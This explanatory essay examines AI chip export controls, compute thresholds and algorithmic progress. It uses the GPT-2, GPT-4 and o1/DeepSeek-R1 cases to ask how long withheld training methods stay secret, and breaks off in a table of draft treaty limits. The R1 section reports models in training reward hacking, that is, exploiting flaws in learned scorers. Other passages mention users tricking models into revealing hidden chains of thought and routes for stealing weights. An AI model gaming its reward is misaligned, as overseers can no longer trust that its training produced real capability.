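# Controls on trained AI models as a complement to compute regulation: export thresholds and withheld training methods

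## How frontier capabilities spread, and what compute controls miss

Compute regulation governs artificial intelligence through the hardware used to produce it. Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips, so a government that decides who may buy or rent those chips can influence who trains such models. The United States has taken this approach towards China since October 2022. Governments can also forbid the export or release of trained models above some threshold, and developers can keep their training methods secret, by choice or under instruction. The argument for adding these controls is that creating a new capability can take tens of thousands of chips, while copying it takes very few and recreating it takes fewer every year.

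### Compute, weights and thresholds

*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies. Thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps changing.

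Training produces *weights*, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells *API access*, which lets customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. A *frontier model*, open or closed, is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

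Chips are a convenient point of control because few companies can make them. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories need. A relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Model weights are much harder to control. Those of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. And while a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train, a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Barnett concludes that governments should concentrate on training, since containing a finished model would mean monitoring even small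 clusters.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export advanced chips to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the entity operates (law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

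US policy has loosened for one class of chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor in China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The licence conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

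Renting computing capacity remained a wide gap in the controls. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that reading, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could still rent time on the same chip in a third country.

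The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. A data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence, and centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind online shops and social media companies use.

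The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if exporters meet a reporting requirement, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse standing in the export control system.

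According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unified whole. At 21,000 TPP per chip, the limit is about 570 chips. Running 16-bit calculations at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, those chips would perform roughly 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of a 10^26 training run. The rule therefore applies well below frontier scale, unless a customer can split one training run across several unconnected rentals. It restricts running models much less, because a firm that already has a strong model's weights can run copies of it on a small fraction of 570 chips.

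The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled items in January 2025. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it, including the export classification for model weights. American export regulation thus became stricter about computing power on the same day that it dropped its category for model weights.

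How much the chip rules achieve will depend on enforcement and on how many chips China can make itself. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group (2 December 2026), estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms under a loose and a strict US policy. Under the loose policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, it enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling and rolls back the H200 licences.

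| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output stays weak | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict rather than loose controls would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from 6x to 12x. In its 2030 projections, Chinese manufacturing matters at least as much as American enforcement, because strict controls against a strong Chinese industry leave the same 5x gap as loose controls against a weak one. The firm thinks a muddled policy between strict and loose is most likely. Its ratios compare national totals, not the compute that the best laboratory in each country can put into one training run.

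### The routes by which a capability spreads

Chip controls act most directly on *independent training*, in which a second developer gathers its own hardware, data and staff and builds a comparable model. Even here, their effect is limited. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model developed under the export controls. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 GPUs, which are less powerful than H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1, at 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million hours on H100s. The comparison omits the experiments before each final run, and the two models are not equal in every respect, but these caveats are unlikely to account for an elevenfold difference. Josephson attributes the difference to better methods.

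*Published methods* are the easiest help for a second developer to get. Training methods include a model's architecture, the preparation of its data, the algorithms and the many settings that make a large training run succeed. Developers in any country can read a paper that describes these methods, and they then need fewer chips, though still some, to reach the same capabilities.

*Released weights* let others use a model without training one. When a developer posts the weights, as the Chinese makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have done, recipients need only enough hardware to run the model, and they can modify it. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If only a limited group received the weights, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

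*Distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, works through ordinary API access and never touches the original weights.

*Theft* of a model's weights gives the thief the same access that a public release gives everyone. Frontier training makes theft easier because developers run many copies of the weights on different hardware and save many intermediate versions. Barnett adds that an attacker might extract weights from the physical signals that chips give off, and that a developer could smuggle weights out of its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model has been deleted.

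A limit on chips raises the cost of independent training and distillation, since both require a training run, but it has little effect on anyone who obtains released or stolen weights.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Even if all the shortcuts were closed, and leading developers released nothing and lost nothing, capabilities would still spread, because the cost of reproducing them falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) presents a simple model of this process. The model centers on *compute efficiency*, the rate at which money spent on training turns into performance. Compute efficiency rises when better hardware gives more operations per dollar or better algorithms need fewer operations for a given result.

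Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, illustrate the scale with image recognition. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Two trends roughly account for this fall. Hardware price performance doubled about every two years, and algorithmic advances halved the necessary compute every nine months, which together reduced the cost about 3.6-fold a year.

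Rising efficiency has two effects in the model. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance over time, so the actors with the largest budgets also advance. As a result, when a small company can train what the leader trained two years earlier, the leader already has something better.

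For a government worried about a particular dangerous capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, the access effect matters most. The capability appears first at a large developer, and Heim and Pilz call the time before many less wealthy groups can reproduce it a critical period. Controls on the leader's model can protect that period and controls on chips can lengthen it, but neither makes it permanent. To make use of the time, Heim and Pilz want leading developers to warn governments early and to build defences with their stronger models, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. In biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, they doubt that a better model would be enough, and they suggest that governments prepare ways to delay the spread itself, including tighter control over compute.

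The performance effect matters for a different aim, staying ahead of a rival. It implies that falling costs do not by themselves erase a lead. It also means that overseeing the few largest developers still covers the most capable models, even as older capabilities spread to smaller developers.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that every actor benefits equally from efficiency gains and keeps its investment constant. In practice, leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which extends their lead. Performance ceilings reduce that lead, because followers can catch up once the leader can no longer improve.

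Three MIT researchers, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, take that last point much further. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, summarises their comparison of a leading model, with training investment growing 3.6-fold a year, and a "meek" one on a constant budget of $1,000. They used scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. The leading model pulls ahead at first. Then each further increase in compute reduces error by less, hardware and algorithms keep improving for everybody, and the gap closes. They infer that restrictions on hardware may not be enough, and that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research too.

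The argument is weakest where it infers capability from prediction error. A small difference in error can separate a model that completes a long task from one that fails halfway. The researchers also concede that their result may not hold for models trained on synthetic data, or in competitive settings, where a slight edge can decide the outcome. Their argument supports the access effect more strongly than it supports the claim that leaders will lose their lead.

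### How fast the compute requirement falls

The length of the critical period depends on the speed of *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which is wide enough to justify almost any policy.

The low figures roughly agree. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, halving about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. A paper by Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3-fold a year by taking the fall in the prices of open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is only partly reassuring, since Amodei's figure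 is openly a guess and the Gundlach estimate starts from prices.

The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues for halting frontier development, and Barnett also works there. Its analysis fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently at each date, and estimated progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

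Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The standard low estimate, by Ho and colleagues, covers 2012 to 2023 and *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate includes *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, and where much recent progress has occurred. MIRI also measures *catch-up*, or how few resources somebody needs to reach a level of capability that already exists, so its figure includes whatever followers gained from reading the leaders' papers or learning from their models' outputs. Catch-up is the more relevant quantity for export policy, but it was measured while those routes were open, and controls on models aim to close some of them.

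The estimate of 60 may be too high for several reasons. Developers of later models may have tuned them to the tests, and test questions end up in training data. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* casts doubt on all such estimates because they depend on limited data and on "dubious statistical assumptions". Relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI still considers a several-fold gain each year well supported, and a gain of ten-fold or more possible. It also suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the gain. If so, a developer that hides its algorithms but lets others see or copy its data leaves the main source of the gain unprotected.

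At any of these rates, a fixed threshold would stop covering the capabilities it was set to catch. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year at 3-fold progress, 10^25 at 10-fold and 1.7 × 10^24 at 60-fold. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction brings in more developers.

### A formula for the delay

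The pieces fit into a short calculation. Let *C* be the compute that a capability took when it first appeared, *c* the compute that a restricted actor can assemble, and *g* the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years the capability takes *C/g^t*. The restricted actor catches up when this has fallen to *c*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C/c*) / ln(*g*).

The illustrative figures below use a *C/c* of 100, as if the leader had used 10^26 FLOP and the restricted actor had 10^24.

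| Yearly fall in requirement, *g* | Delay with *c* fixed | Delay if *c* grows as hardware gets cheaper | Extra delay from doubling *C/c* (with *c* fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 5 | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 3.6 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 months |

The third column is for an actor with a constant budget who can buy chips on the open market, assuming price performance doubles every two years. Chip controls are meant to keep that actor in the second column and to make *c* smaller from the start.

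The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so widening the gap adds only a modest delay. Doubling it from 6 to 12, as Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to do in 2027, adds as much time as doubling it from 100 to 200. If Rhodium's national totals are a fair guide to individual training runs, strict enforcement would add between two and eight months. That may be worthwhile if a defence needs eight months, but the modest gain is also a reason to look at the other term in the formula.

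When a developer releases a model's weights, the delay is zero for anyone able to run the model, whatever the values of *C*, *c* and *g*. The same is true for anyone who steals the weights.

Withholding methods affects *g*, the follower's rate. If secrecy cut *g* from 10 to 5, the delay would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 years. To get the same delay through chip controls alone, with *g* still at 10, a government would have to widen the gap from 100 to roughly 730. Chip controls may also slow a follower's progress on methods, if Josephson is right that the largest algorithmic gains take a lot of compute to find and use.

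Secrecy may not be able to halve *g*, because followers make their own discoveries and secrets get out. Suppose a follower discovers nothing and each new method becomes common knowledge after a fixed time. The follower's methods then lag the leader's by that time, and the delay grows by the same amount. Under these assumptions, lengthening the delay by 0.9 years requires every important method to stay secret for about ten months.

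## GPT-2, GPT-4 and o1: how long withheld methods stayed secret

OpenAI has three times announced a new capability while withholding some of what others would need to reproduce it. It withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, the design of GPT-4 in 2023, and both the training method of its reasoning model o1 and the text of that model's reasoning in 2024. Other developers caught up within about a year each time, and within four months for o1.

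### GPT-2: six months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam as the misuses OpenAI feared. The company therefore withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, but published a paper on the model and a much smaller version with about 124 million parameters.

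OpenAI conceded in the announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It aimed to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May the company adopted a *staged release*, publishing successively larger versions and watching how people used each one. It released a 355-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

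By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter version. Yet nobody had released a full-size model, and several groups held theirs back out of the same caution as OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's final report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

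The first public copy came later in August from two Brown University master's students who had no experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that the students started from the public code of Grover, a similar model, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released its dataset, but it had disclosed that it selected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The students gathered such links themselves, removed Wikipedia pages because common tests draw on them, and deleted near-duplicates and very short documents. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and their attempts to reach OpenAI's researchers failed. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test sets. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

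The lag from announcement to public copy was six months, and almost none of it was due to compute. A follower who can afford the original training run doesn't have to wait for more compute, so the delay formula gives a lag of zero. The six months came from engineering work and from groups choosing not to release what they had, since at least five had the capability before anyone released it to the public. The case is also a weak test of secret methods, because OpenAI had outlined its method and withheld mainly what the method produced.

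It is hard to show that the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. The full model, which OpenAI withheld longest, scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" no longer works against motivated actors once a developer has described a model and released smaller versions. They expected staged release to slow mainly people with low or moderate skill.

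They also admitted that before the announcement OpenAI could not say how soon other laboratories would build something similar, and that afterwards it could rarely find out how far replications had got. A developer needs that information to decide how long withholding is worthwhile.

MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding a large language model also hampered people trying to build defences, because such models were then the best tools for countering machine-written text.

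Falling costs would have ended the secrecy anyway. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model to GPT-2's level in three hours for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison 2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year over those seven years.

### GPT-4: about a year

By March 2023 OpenAI had become much less forthcoming. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results at length. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

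OpenAI disclosed very little about how it built GPT-4. It said that the model is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and that it learned to predict text from public and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers guide further training. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. A company concerned only with competition would have withheld the same details, so the omissions don't show how much safety mattered to OpenAI. OpenAI also said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

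One disclosure was useful to rivals all the same. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error in advance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted the curve

*L* = *aC^b* + *L₀*,

where *L* is the error in predicting text, *C* is training compute, *L₀* is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the small models. A company deciding whether to pay for a huge training run now knew that results at that scale were predictable, and roughly what scores the money would buy. OpenAI could hardly have sold the model while hiding that.

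Anthropic had matched GPT-4 within about a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better model than GPT-4 (quoted by Willison). He also wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier (quoted by the technology site BGR), or between January and April 2024. Anthropic was therefore training a better model 10 to 13 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The lag may be shorter, since Anthropic or another developer could have matched GPT-4 with an earlier model. DeepSeek had passed GPT-4's MMLU score by December 2024, when its V3 model scored 88.5%.

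Outsiders cannot work out how much of that year was due to secrecy, because OpenAI concealed the training compute. Without that figure, they cannot separate the effect of scarce chips from the effect of missing knowledge. The omission is also a problem for governments, whose compute thresholds are useless if they cannot learn how much compute a developer used. Governments have since tried to fix this with disclosure laws. People also carried knowledge between companies. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and left to found Anthropic before GPT-4 came out. He and his colleagues would not have had GPT-4's final recipe, but they had years of experience training its predecessors.

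### o1: four months

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long *chain of thought*, trying and correcting steps, before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved, at the first attempt, 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best general model until then, solved about a tenth.

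OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more computing time on each problem. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts.

OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought and instead showed users a summary written by the model. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users reasoning that might then be objectionable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained about one of them, that customers pay for reasoning text they never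 see.

Hiding the chains of thought gives a competitive advantage because a rival that can read them can train its own model to imitate them, a form of distillation. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that some companies hide the text because this makes distillation much harder, although users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model called R1 and described how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

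| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions. Even allowing for some difference, R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. It was well behind in factual recall, which depends more on the underlying model than on reasoning.

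### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had already trained to predict text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to only the parameters in use, the six-times rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of a 10^26 threshold.

The researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well.

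1. The researchers drew 32 questions with checkable answers, from a pool of mathematics, programming, science and logic problems.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each had to contain its reasoning, set off by markers, and then a final answer.
3. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it ran the code against tests. Attempts in the right format earned a further reward.
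4. An algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) compared each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question.
5. The algorithm adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*),

where *r_i* is the score of attempt *i* and *r* stands for all 16 scores. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a much stronger effect. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

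For step 5, let *ρ_i* be the probability that the updated model gives to attempt *i*, divided by the probability under the model that produced it. GRPO maximises the average over all attempts of

min(*ρ_i A_i*, clip(*ρ_i*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A_i*) − *βD*.

The clip function keeps *ρ_i* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. Once a good attempt has become 1 + *ε* times as likely, raising its probability further brings no gain, so one lucky batch cannot change the model too much. *D* measures the model's drift from a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for that drift. DeepSeek set *ε* to 10 for R1 after finding that a low value hurt performance and a high one could make training unstable. A paper that reports such settings can save its readers weeks of trial and error.

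The usual algorithm for such training, PPO, needs a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO replaces that model with the group average, which saves memory and computation. This saving is its main advantage, because carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model. Guo and colleagues attribute their success instead to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute, applied to a strong base model.

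They had avoided using another neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find and exploit flaws in such a scorer, which researchers call *reward hacking*. They also left out mathematical proofs, because a program could not easily check them.

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. This training included no examples of long reasoning, and R1-Zero learned from answers that a program could check. Hiding o1's chains of thought protects against imitation, but R1-Zero's results undercut the case for hiding them to keep the capability from others.

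R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judging model rates the tested model's answers above those of a reference model.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
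| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions, adapted from R1-Zero's output | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reasoning | Repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Filtered examples | Sampled many answers and kept the correct ones; fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 other examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
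| 4. General use | Ran reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, with learned scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero in mathematics, so the extra stages mostly made the model more useful for other tasks. The order of the stages also matters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that learned scorers are feasible in the last stage only because the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. But DeepSeek used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Publication did not settle every detail. According to the survey, the third stage continued from the model produced by the second, but DeepSeek's list of settings shows it starting again from the base model.

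The reasoning stages added about 5% to the computing cost of training V3. DeepSeek ran 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Including data preparation, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at the same rate. Neither dollar figure covers salaries or earlier experiments.

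### Why the method spread so fast

A developer that already had a strong base model could easily afford R1's training, and DeepSeek had far more chips than the job required. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the company operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and may owe some of its efficiency to compute it acquired before the export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had around 50,000 chips of various kinds. He relied on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, and thought some of the chips must have reached the company through smuggling or shell companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint, but the embargo did not limit training at the scale of R1's reasoning stages.

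DeepSeek may also have been close to the method before OpenAI announced anything. Its researchers had introduced GRPO earlier in 2024, in work on mathematics. Another developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ, before R1 came out.

Outputs from OpenAI's models may also have helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding them on purpose. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of deliberate distillation, an accusation Amodei declined to judge.

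Anyone who read the o1 announcement in September 2024 knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, and that results kept improving with more of it. The method turned out to be simple, so a capable team that knew it existed had a good chance of finding it. That knowledge and parallel work are probably enough to explain the four-month lag, even if DeepSeek copied nothing.

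### An expected point on the cost curve?

R1's release started an argument about American policy, and many commentators said it showed that export controls on chips were not working. By the same logic, OpenAI's secrecy had also failed, because a Chinese company had reproduced OpenAI's most closely guarded method in four months and published the result.

Amodei replied that nothing unusual had happened. Data Center Dynamics reports his arithmetic for the base model. At his estimated rate of progress, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o could be expected to cost a third or a quarter as much by the end of 2024. V3 was worse than those models, and making up the difference would take about twice the compute. Together, these factors imply a cost about eight times lower, which made V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". The new development, in his view, was that a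 Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected reduction. He judged V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

The numbers are plausible, since eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million and Amodei has put the cost of training Sonnet at a few tens of millions. He was not neutral, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and, as OODA Loop notes, had recently co-written an article calling for stronger export controls. But he made the fair point to ChinaTalk that the controls were never likely to keep a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, and could be more successful at keeping it from getting a million.

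The argument defends chip controls reasonably well, because one efficient model does not refute a policy aimed at much larger training runs. It is a weaker defence of secrecy. Amodei's curve describes the cost of V3, but the method OpenAI had concealed was the reasoning stage, which cost a twentieth as much. The curve also already includes the effects of publication, job changes and copying, which are among the reasons costs fall for everyone. DeepSeek arrived on trend, about when it would have with the usual amount of leakage, whereas effective secrecy should have delayed it.

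### Estimates of the lag

Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months dates from January 2025 and covers one company. He thought the United States should aim for a two-year lead over China and that a longer one was not feasible. If costs fall fourfold each year, the rate he gave, a two-year lead requires a 16-fold advantage in compute under the delay formula.

The same formula gives a rough forecast. Rhodium Group projects compute ratios for 2027 of 7 under loose controls and 12 under strict ones. If those ratios carry over to single training runs, a fourfold yearly fall implies a lag of 17 to 22 months, while MIRI's faster catch-up rates imply 6 to 11 months.

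None of these numbers isolates the effect of secrecy. Each lag is the time between two public releases, and a laboratory may have had its model for months before announcing it. The lag also depends on the test, as R1's results in mathematics and factual recall show. The forecasts assume that methods will keep leaking as usual, but secrecy is supposed to reduce that leakage.

The time rivals take to copy a model can be a misleading measure of how well secrecy works, because their resources differ. Two students released a public copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI described its method in outline. OpenAI concealed o1's method, but a well-funded company matched the model in four months. By 2024, far more people, money and chips were devoted to trying to match each new result. Measuring the effect of secrecy properly would require two capabilities of similar difficulty, one published and one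 withheld, and followers with similar compute.

Secrecy may also matter more over several generations of models than for matching a single one. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a thief could run a stolen model without much trouble, but that developing the next model from it would be substantially harder because the original developer had optimised the stolen one for a different cluster. The thief would have the leader's current capability but still lack much of the knowledge that produced it.

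## Proposals to restrict AI research alongside compute caps

Keeping a method secret does not stop others from finding it. DeepSeek worked out a method like the one OpenAI used for o1 within months and published it. Some researchers therefore want governments to restrict the research itself by treaty, alongside a cap on training compute.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, and negotiations towards an international agency to enforce it. The fullest proposal to combine a cap with research restrictions is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), which would also limit research into better algorithms and chips. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and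 carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What the draft agreement would ban

The draft sets several limits on training and hardware.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that already exists | Prohibited |
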